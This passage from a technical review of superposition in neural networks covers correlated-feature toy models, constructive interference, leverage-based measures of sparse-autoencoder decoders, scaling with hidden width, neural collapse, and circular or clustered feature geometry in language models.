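| Probability that a pair is active | Arrangement of the three pairs | Distinct directions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon with partners side by side | 6 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged | 5 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged | 4 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All pairs merged | 3 |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to principal component analysis | – |

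Independent features also occupy fewer directions as they become denser, but there the network drops features instead of merging them.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that superposition and principal component analysis (PCA) are complementary strategies, with PCA doing better as features become denser or more correlated. This experiment supports the claim about density. It did not vary correlation separately, and their recipe for correlated features makes correlation fall as density rises. The correlation coefficient between partners is 0.74 when a pair is active 5% of the time, 0.6 at 50%, and zero when the pair is always active, because the partners' values are independent. The pairs merged as density rose, even though they were becoming less correlated.

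### Larger sets

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two sets of ten correlated features. Within each set the ten vectors were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole stored two features per dimension. They call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If real networks also have this structure, researchers could study only the inputs that activate one such set and apply methods like PCA to them, without having to deal with superposition.

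Frame theory allows this arrangement but does not require it, because any two orthonormal bases together form a tight frame. The ReLU loss, however, depends on how the two bases are placed relative to each other. When only one set is active, the other set's readouts stay at zero for every input only if no inner product between the sets is positive. The second basis must then be the negative of the first, up to order. The best arrangement is therefore ten digons, each containing one feature from each set.

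The same logic applies to two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that these usually ended as an octahedron in which opposite corners came from different sets. Six features can be divided into three opposite pairs in 15 ways, all of which give the same octahedron. Only six of these ways avoid pairing members of the same set, and they have a loss of $p^2$. The other nine have two same-set pairs and a loss of $2p/3 + p^2/3$, which is about 14 times as high at $p = 0.05$.

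Training reached the octahedron in distinct stages, each visible as a step in the loss curve. It began with the linear solution that PCA would give, then moved to arrangements that use the ReLU. Some networks went straight to an antiprism and others straight to opposite pairs, probably depending on which was closer when the linear stage ended.

### When interference carries the signal

In all these experiments the network either avoided interference between correlated features or lost information when it merged them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this omits an important case, where the inputs have enough shared structure that interference from other features can supply part of the correct answer.

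Their derivation starts from the linear network. The best Gram matrix for it is the projection onto the $m$ principal components with the largest variance. Suppose the covariance matrix has rank at most $m$. Every input then lies in an $m$-dimensional subspace, if we measure the features from their means where necessary, and the projection leaves every input unchanged. So $Gx = x$, and for feature $i$ this reads

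$$|w_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j = x_i.$$

Moving the first term to the other side gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j = (1-|w_i|^2)\,x_i.$$

The left-hand side is the interference, which is proportional to the signal. It never has the opposite sign, because a projection has no diagonal entry above 1. The feature's own vector can be short, since the other features contribute the rest of the readout. For the two features that are always equal, $|w_i|^2 = \frac12$ and half of each readout comes from the other feature.

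Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. They say a feature is in linear superposition if its vector overlaps with others but a linear decoder can still recover it to a chosen accuracy. The digon, which no linear decoder can read accurately, is the standard example of non-linear superposition.

Projecting onto $m$ principal components corresponds to weights with $WW^T = I$, so the feature vectors still form a tight frame. In a linear network, the frame condition holds for both correlated and independent features, but the vectors for correlated features lack the low coherence typical of well-spread vectors.

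The covariance matrix of real data is seldom exactly low-rank. The linear network's error is then the total variance of the components it leaves out, so constructive interference works well when a few components contain most of the variance. The correlated pairs used in 2022 suited constructive interference poorly. Prieto and colleagues point out that every principal component of that data had substantial variance, so dropping components made the members of a pair indistinguishable.

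### Twelve features on a cycle

To see which mechanism a ReLU network would use, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 binary features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. For each input, they picked a position on the circle, added a little noise, and activated each feature with a probability that falls with its distance from that position. With the default settings they list, the nearest month is active with probability 0.95, its neighbours with 0.91, months two steps away with 0.62, and the opposite month with about 0.001. Around four of the 12 features are active per input, so the features are not sparse.

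The linear network projected the features onto the leading principal components at every width. What the ReLU network did depended on the number of hidden dimensions:

| Hidden dimensions | Arrangement in the ReLU network |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | The circle, as in the linear network |
| 6 to 10 | Digons |
| 12 | Every feature at right angles to the others |

In the ideal version of the circle, the 12 vectors are 30 degrees apart in a plane and each has squared length $\frac16$. They form a regular 12-sided polygon, but for a different reason from the pentagons and hexagons of independent features. The large overlap between neighbouring vectors is useful here because neighbouring months are active together. Five-sixths of each readout comes from the other features. The order of the features around the polygon also matters, whereas independent features could be placed in any order.

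The switch happens at six dimensions because twelve features make six digons, which need six dimensions. With fewer dimensions, a network that uses digons has to drop some features, and this adds a lot to the loss because each feature is active about a third of the time. Digons form even though the features are dense, because the network puts anticorrelated features opposite each other. Months on opposite sides of the circle are active together on about 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% if they were independent.

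This experiment does not meet the rank condition exactly. Each feature's random draw adds its own variance, so the covariance matrix has full rank and a network with two hidden dimensions can only approximate the inputs. The circle is the best linear approximation in two dimensions. Prieto and colleagues repeated the test with features arranged on a figure of eight and on a sphere. With two or three hidden dimensions, the Gram matrices of the linear and ReLU networks were similar. In wider networks the matrices diverged, and each feature of the ReLU network interfered with only a few others.

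### Words that occur together

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the synthetic features with words. From WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they removed common words such as prepositions and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Each input covers a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one binary feature per word, which is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in the block. This is called a "bag of words" because it ignores order and repetition. There are 1,621,198 training inputs and 180,133 validation inputs. The network is the 2022 toy model.

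One advantage of this set-up over studies of language models is that the true features are known. The correlations between them come from real text, although the researchers chose to treat words as features.

With 200 hidden dimensions, the feature vectors formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker. If features were independent, there would be no reason to expect such clusters, and the packing account predicts that features often active together will be separated, at least when there is room. Prieto and colleagues identified the clusters in two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, which can distort distances, but they also appeared with two other mapping methods.

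The clusters were still visible among words that the network reconstructed badly, with less than 30% of their variance explained. In the 200-dimensional network, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had their own regions within a larger science cluster, although the network only partially recovered many of those words. The components that a rare word shares with related words are enough to place it near them but not to distinguish it from them.

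The months of the year formed a circle, as in the synthetic experiment. In the text, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. PCA gives a circle both for the 12 month features in the data and for their vectors in a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance, and no month's vector was orthogonal to all the others, so the months are in linear superposition by the paper's definition.

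However, meeting that definition is weak evidence for constructive interference. The definition requires some overlap and accurate linear decoding, and a set of long, nearly perpendicular vectors would meet both requirements even though interference contributed almost nothing. A better test compares how well the network reconstructs a word on its own and in context. If interference were only noise, the network would reconstruct a word best when no other word is active.

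When "Christmas" is the only active word, the model outputs 0.2 for it instead of the correct value of 1. In 81% of the validation inputs that contain "Christmas", the other words bring this output closer to 1. "December" is one of the words that help. When all 12 months occur, their contributions almost cancel, so a text that lists every month does not produce a false "Christmas".

The effect is stronger for words connected with the Beatles. The network barely reconstructs these words when they appear alone, but across the validation data it explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context improved the output in every validation input that contained it, and words such as "barometric" contributed to the improvement.

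The ReLU still matters for these words. When a text about 1960s pop music doesn't mention the Beatles, the related words push up the readout for "Beatles", which should be zero. A negative bias and the ReLU remove most of these false signals, but they also make the network underestimate the word when it occurs in an unusual context.

Prieto and colleagues counted how many words needed each mechanism in a network with 800 dimensions, treating a word as recovered once half of its variance was explained. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. So even with realistic correlations, almost nine out of ten of these 4,595 words were in non-linear superposition. The count does not test whether they formed digons or other polytopes.

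The main results also appeared in networks trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In these networks, the days of the week formed a circle. A small transformer trained to list the words that had appeared so far in a passage also showed clusters and a circle of months.

### The effect of weight decay

The clusters that had faded at 800 dimensions came back when Prieto and colleagues trained with weight decay, which penalizes the total squared length of the feature vectors, $\|W\|_F^2$. Their explanation compares what the two mechanisms need. In a network that filters interference with a ReLU, $\|W\|_F^2$ is close to the number of stored features, which is $n$ if the network stores them all. The low-rank solution is a projection of rank $m$, and the total squared length equals the trace of the projection:

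$$\|W\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(W^TW) = m.$$

For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the two totals differ by a factor of 50.

This comparison makes the advantage look larger than it often is, because a network that filters interference does not have to store every feature. It can store 400 features as digons in 200 dimensions, with a total squared length of 400, only twice that of the projection. The factor of 50 applies to networks that store all the features.

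In the example of two features on a line, the digon has a total squared length of 2 and the shared direction has 1. Weight decay therefore adds more to the digon's loss, so the shared direction becomes the better choice at a level of co-activation below $\frac47$. Prieto and colleagues compared many widths and found that clusters persisted in wider networks with weight decay than without it. This fits their explanation, but the maps show only clustering, not how much of each readout comes from interference.

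### Circles without correlation

Features can form a circle without correlated inputs. Networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, also arrange numbers in circles, even when every pair of numbers occurs together equally often. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of features.

A presence-coding feature records whether a discrete property holds, such as whether a text contains the word "cat", and a linear classifier can read it from the hidden state. The task doesn't require the features for "January" and "February" to be near each other, so any orderly arrangement of such features must come from correlations and limited space in the hidden state.

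A value-coding feature is a number that a linear function can read from the hidden state, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. If a network stores the sine and cosine of an angle as two features in perpendicular directions, its hidden states form a circle when plotted along those directions. The circle can therefore arise without superposition.

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which each pair of inputs appeared only once. One was addition modulo 113. In the other, a network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to predict in which of eight directions one lay from the other. Subtracting the cities' coordinates solves this task, and the network learned those coordinates. A linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

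They then removed parts of the representation:

| | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

In both tasks, the value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions but supported most of the performance. The evidence for the circle of months is different, since the order of the months around it matches how often they occur together in the text. Researchers who find a circle in a network therefore need to check the input statistics, because the shape alone fits either explanation. The circle could also be a regular polygon of independent features, although the toy model has produced such polygons only with a few corners.

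### Polytopes or principal components

The two accounts differ less than their descriptions of interference suggest. Both concern the same network and loss, and which arrangement has the lower error depends on the data. Small polytopes do well when features are rarely active together, because they are either sparse or mutually exclusive, and the network has enough dimensions to store most of the features that matter. Principal components do better when features are often active together, a few components contain most of the variance, and the network is narrow or weight decay penalizes long vectors.

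Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that correlation alone does not determine how features are arranged. Features that are often active together may need to be far apart or close together, depending on the rest of the data and the training objective. The arrangement also depends on the number of hidden dimensions. Changing that number while keeping the data the same changed the 12 cyclic features from a circle to digons.

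Prieto and colleagues say they lack a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates between these extremes, and they studied only networks whose readout uses the same weights as the encoder. Some of their experiments also change several conditions at once. When they combined more text into each input, a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output, and fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance. But the inputs also became denser, which by itself favors principal components.

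Different groups of features can change their arrangement at different network widths. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals as they increased the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks, both groups were arranged in order. At a larger width, the months, which are more frequent than the numerals, had become nearly perpendicular to one another, while the numerals still overlapped and kept their order.

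## Measurements on trained networks

Researchers chose the features in the bag-of-words experiments, but the features of real language and image models are unknown. For these models, researchers measure vectors that may represent the features, such as the directions a sparse autoencoder finds or the output vectors of a language model's tokens, and can compare them with the bounds from frame theory. Random vectors often score as close to a bound as these vectors do, so a close score alone is not good evidence that training has arranged the features well.

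### Leverage and the least possible cross-talk

Borobia and colleagues calculate the least interference, or cross-talk, that any linear readout could have for a given set of feature vectors. Suppose we read feature $i$ by taking the inner product of the hidden state with some vector $g$, scaled so that $g\cdot w_i = 1$. The cross-talk is the sum of $(g\cdot w_j)^2$ over all the other features. If $F = WW^T$ is the frame operator, the same sum with feature $i$ included is $g^TFg$, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

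$$1 = (g\cdot w_i)^2 \le (g^TFg)\,(w_i^TF^{-1}w_i).$$

The last factor is the leverage $h_i$ of feature $i$. The cross-talk is therefore at least $1/h_i - 1$, and the readout $g = F^{-1}w_i/h_i$ reaches this minimum.

The proof that feature dimensionalities add up to at most $m$ uses leverage as the upper limit on $D_i$. The leverages add up to exactly $m$ if the vectors span the space. A leverage of 1 means no combination of the other vectors equals $w_i$. A leverage near 0 means the others can reproduce $w_i$ with small coefficients, which makes the feature hard to read separately.

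Over all features, the least cross-talk is $\sum_i 1/h_i - n$. Because the leverages have a fixed sum, this total is smallest when each of them is $m/n$. It then equals $n(n-m)/m$, the same number as the lowest total squared overlap of $n$ unit vectors. Borobia and colleagues divide the actual total by this minimum:

$$R = \frac{m}{n(n-m)}\left(\sum_i \frac1{h_i} - n\right).$$

The ratio $R$ is 1 exactly when all features have the same leverage, and it rises as leverage becomes more uneven.

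A ratio of 1 does little to identify the arrangement. The octahedron, the six diagonals of the icosahedron and the three duplicated vectors in space all give every feature a leverage of $\frac12$, so $R = 1$ for each. Borobia and colleagues make the same point with several copies of one orthonormal basis, which reach the minimum even though no decoder can tell the copies apart.

A higher ratio doesn't rule out regular shapes either. A triangle with a perpendicular digon uses all the capacity of three dimensions, but its leverages are $\frac23$ and $\frac12$, which gives $R = 1.05$. A digon with a single perpendicular vector has $R = \frac43$. Dropped features have an even larger effect, because a vector of length zero has zero leverage. Thirty digons in 30 dimensions have $R = 1$ if we count only the 60 stored features, but $R$ is infinite if we also count 340 dropped ones.

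Random vectors have nearly equal leverages, so they score almost perfectly. Borobia and colleagues generated seven Gaussian matrices with 4.5 to 85 vectors per dimension and found ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. This result depends on using the best linear readout. If each feature is read out with its own vector, as in the toy model, the cross-talk of random unit vectors is about $(n-1)/(n-m)$ times the minimum. This factor is 2 for two features per dimension and 1.07 for sixteen, and Borobia and colleagues measured 1.999 and 1.066 in 128 dimensions.

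### Released autoencoders

Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 matrices that other groups had released. According to their abstract and their list of matrices, 24 are sparse-autoencoder decoders and 16 are weight matrices from a language model's own layers, although they call all 40 sparse autoencoders in the main text. The decoders come from autoencoders trained on Qwen models (11), SmolLM2-135M (10) and Pythia-160m (3), and each contains one vector for every feature that its autoencoder found. The other 16 matrices come from LFM2.5-350M, and their columns are the directions in which individual neurons write their output. They are evidence about neurons, which need not correspond to features.

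All 40 matrices had a higher ratio than a random matrix of the same shape. The lowest was 1.0055 and the highest 1.2018, both for Qwen decoders.

| Vectors | Matrices | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian | 7 | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Autoencoders on Qwen models | 11 | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| Autoencoders on Pythia-160m | 3 | 1.0674–1.0749 |
| Autoencoders on SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0105–1.1351 |
| Autoencoders on a randomly initialised SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0038–1.0065 |

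The last row tests whether autoencoder training alone makes leverage uneven. The research group EleutherAI trained two sets of autoencoders with the same recipe and data, one on SmolLM2-135M and one on an untrained copy with random weights. At each of the ten layers, the autoencoder for the trained model had the higher ratio. Most of the unevenness therefore comes from what the model learned. The ratios for the untrained copy were still slightly above the 1.0001 of the random matrix of the same shape, so fitting an autoencoder seems to add a little unevenness. The lowest Qwen ratio falls inside the range for the untrained copy, although the Qwen decoder has a different shape.

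The ratio depended more on the layer than on the number of features. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at layer 30. In Pythia-160m, it stayed near 1.07 as the number of vectors per dimension rose from 5 to 85.

Borobia and colleagues also used leverage to calculate how many active features guarantee a failure. If a feature's leverage is low enough, no single linear readout with a threshold can correctly detect whether that feature is active for every possible combination of active features. These combinations include ones that may never occur in real text. Failure was guaranteed with 4 to 40 fewer active features in the released matrices than in random matrices of the same shape.

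They also note that the calculation gives every vector the same weight, so an autoencoder feature that never activates still changes the leverage of the others. They acknowledge that the comparison with an untrained model uses only a single pair, and that they did not test whether a higher ratio makes an autoencoder less useful, for example in reconstructing activations or steering a model.

Random baselines matter for other measures of autoencoders too. Shi and colleagues write that autoencoders whose vectors barely moved from their random starting directions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

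### Squared and fourth-power error

The 400 small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained show how much the loss can affect leverage. With two features per dimension, the ratios were:

| Hidden dimensions | Squared error | Fourth-power error | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 |

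Borobia and colleagues attribute the high ratios to large differences in vector length. In an earlier set of networks with 100 features and 50 dimensions, training with squared error gave leverages from 0.009 to 0.994, while training with fourth-power error kept them between 0.480 and 0.519. They first rescaled every vector in the released matrices to unit length, which removes this source of unevenness. The ratios near 30 are therefore not comparable with the autoencoders' ratios of at most 1.2.

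These networks also differ from the 2022 toy model. Their inputs can be negative, they apply a ReLU to the hidden layer, and their task is to output the positive part of each input. The networks with even leverage had nearly perfect geometric scores but did worse on this task by the usual measure. Their mean squared error was 0.00119, compared with 0.00083 for the other networks, because they were minimizing a different loss.

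### Scaling with the number of dimensions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* connects the geometry of feature vectors to the lower loss of larger language models. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore trained toy models in which feature frequencies fell with rank. In most runs, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature was proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. Each input had one active feature on average. Most networks had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions.

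They controlled the degree of superposition with weight decay. With enough ordinary weight decay, a network stored about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. Reversing the sign of the weight decay pulled every vector towards length 1, so the network stored all the features. They call this second regime strong superposition. In it, the weight decay setting determined whether the network dropped features, whereas in the networks of Elhage and colleagues this was an outcome of training.

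When networks dropped features, the loss was close to the total frequency of the dropped features times the average squared value of an active feature. This loss followed a power law in $m$ only if the frequencies followed a power law in rank. When networks stored every feature, the loss was roughly proportional to $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions.

The $1/m$ law has a geometric explanation. If only feature $j$ is active, its interference with feature $i$ adds an error of about $(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$, and the typical squared overlap of well-spread vectors is $1/m$. The law failed when frequencies fell very steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5. The loss then fell as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$, an empirical rule for which the paper gives only a heuristic explanation.

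In the runs that stored every feature, the vectors formed two groups, with lengths above 1 for common features and slightly below 1 for rare ones. The group of longer vectors contained about $m^2/2$ features, or all of them when $m^2/2$ exceeded 1,000. $m^2/2$ is close to Gerzon's upper limit on the size of an equiangular tight frame (ETF), and the average squared overlap within the group matched the square of the Welch bound.

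Neither match shows that the vectors formed an ETF. For the networks with 39 dimensions, $m^2/2$ is about 760, but at most 276 lines in 39 dimensions can be equiangular. The average overlap is also a weak test, because the squared Welch bound for 760 vectors in 39 dimensions is 0.0244, while random vectors have an average squared overlap of 0.0256. The overlaps varied less than those of random vectors, which is stronger evidence of structure.

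The rare features had larger overlaps, some close to 1, so some of their vectors pointed in almost the same direction. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* acknowledges that dividing the features into two groups is too simple, because the overlaps probably grow gradually as features become rarer.

### Output layers of language models

Liu, Liu and Gore then studied language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature and its row in the model's output layer as the feature vector. These models have tens of thousands of tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions in the output layer. Every token's vector had a clearly nonzero length, so the models represented every token.

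After they rescaled the vectors to unit length, the average squared overlap was roughly proportional to $1/m$. They also fitted the models' losses on four text collections with the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + \text{constant},$$

using the same $C$ and $a$ for every model but a different constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent $a$ was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the toy model's value of 1. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

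These measurements fit the theory, but they do not show that language models learn frames. Random unit vectors also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, and any arrangement with that average would explain the scaling equally well. *Representational Capacity* (2026) examined models' input token vectors. These are almost perpendicular when training begins because they are random, and training largely preserved this across dozens of models. Models that use the same matrix for input and output tokens had a different structure. In the other models, near-orthogonality may come mostly from the random initialization.

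Wider language models usually also have more layers, which is another difficulty for the loss fit. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* notes that depth should also affect the loss, and suggests that the losses due to width and depth may fall at similar rates because designers increase the two together. The observed exponent could then be close to 1 even though width explains only part of the improvement.

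### Neural collapse

An output layer is a classifier, and in classifiers with fewer classes a simplex appears through neural collapse. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention neural collapse as a case where ETFs appear in the final weight matrix of networks trained for a long time.

A simplified calculation shows why the simplex is the best arrangement. Suppose there are $K$ equally common classes. Every example of class $i$ has the unit vector $w_i$ as its hidden state, and the classifier gives class $j$ the score $s\,w_i\cdot w_j$ for some fixed $s > 0$. The cross-entropy loss for class $i$ is then

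$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{s(w_i\cdot w_j - 1)}\Big).$$

This is a convex function of the inner products, so for any average inner product $u$, the total loss is lowest when all pairs have the same inner product. This minimum falls as $u$ falls. But the squared length of the sum of all the vectors is $K + K(K-1)u$, which cannot be negative, so $u$ is at least $-1/(K-1)$. Every pair in the simplex has this inner product, and the simplex fits whenever the network has at least $K-1$ dimensions.

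The calculation leaves out the earlier layers, which would have to map every example of a class to the same point. It also fixes the vectors' lengths and uses the same vector as hidden state and readout. It therefore shows that the simplex has the lowest loss, but not that training reaches it.

Unequal class sizes break the symmetry. Suppose two classes are common, two are very rare, and each class's loss is weighted by its frequency. As the rare classes' frequency approaches zero, only the common classes' losses matter. These losses depend on each rare vector only through its overlaps with the two common vectors, and they are lowest when the rare vector points directly opposite the sum of the common ones. Both rare vectors therefore merge, and the classifier can no longer tell the two rare classes apart.

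Neural collapse produces a simplex even when there are enough dimensions for the classes to be at right angles. Ten classes would fit at right angles in ten dimensions, but the cross-entropy loss is lower for a simplex, with angles of 96.4 degrees, because negative inner products lower the scores of the wrong classes. In the toy model, negative overlaps bring no benefit when there is a dimension for every feature, since perpendicular vectors already give zero error. Each input to a classifier also belongs to only one class, so the classifier never has to decode several active classes at once, which is the main difficulty in superposition.

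Language models fall between these two cases. They are trained with cross-entropy loss to predict one token at a time, but they have far more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors can't form a simplex. Token frequencies are also very unequal, roughly following a power law with an exponent near 1. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* suggests that cross-entropy may explain why language models store every token without the reversed weight decay that the toy models needed. With this loss, even an unimportant token interferes less if its vector has a negative overlap with the others than if its vector is zero.

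### Circles, clusters and opposite pairs

Researchers have found structures inside language models that differ from the shapes in the 2022 toy model. Engels and colleagues found features such as the months of the year arranged in an ordered circle, and other studies found that related features cluster together. Prieto and colleagues contrast both structures with the regular polytopes expected for independent features, and they reproduced both in their own networks using correlated words.

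Ivanitskiy and colleagues point to recent studies of features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction, including some that need several dimensions. The formula for feature dimensionality assumes one vector per feature, so it cannot be applied directly to a feature that occupies a circle or a curved surface.

None of these findings is a digon or pentagon of separate features. The nearest match comes from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studies a dictionary of concept vectors extracted from the vision model DINOv2. A small but noticeable number of pairs pointed in almost opposite directions, and many of these pairs represented visual patterns with opposite meanings. Training did not bring the vectors closer to a Grassmannian packing, in which all overlaps would be small.

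Toy models place features opposite each other when they are rarely active together. But an opposite pair in a dictionary could equally represent one quantity that takes positive and negative values. A dictionary with nonnegative coefficients needs two opposite vectors to describe such a quantity. If two opposite features are never active together, they produce the same hidden states as a single signed quantity, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the geometry alone.

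The capacity limit also shows that small shapes could account for only a minority of the vectors in a large dictionary. The Qwen autoencoders have 16 vectors per dimension, so the average dimensionality is at most $\frac1{16}$. A corner of a pentagon has dimensionality $\frac25$. At most $\frac52 m$ of the $16m$ vectors, or about 16%, could have a dimensionality this high, and the rest would then have almost none. Most of the vectors must therefore overlap with many others, as random vectors do. This limit applies to the dictionary's vectors, but an autoencoder may use several of them for one feature of the model.

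A polygon in a dictionary would need a further check to establish whether the model stores separate features there. *Into the Rabbit Hull* notes that a dictionary may need extra vectors to cover parts of a manifold. If a model stored an angle as a position on a circle, an autoencoder could cover that circle with five evenly spaced vectors. These would form a regular pentagon even though the model had stored no separate features there. Examining the hidden states could distinguish the two cases, because a continuous angle would fill the whole circle, whereas five sparse features would mostly produce states along five separate directions.
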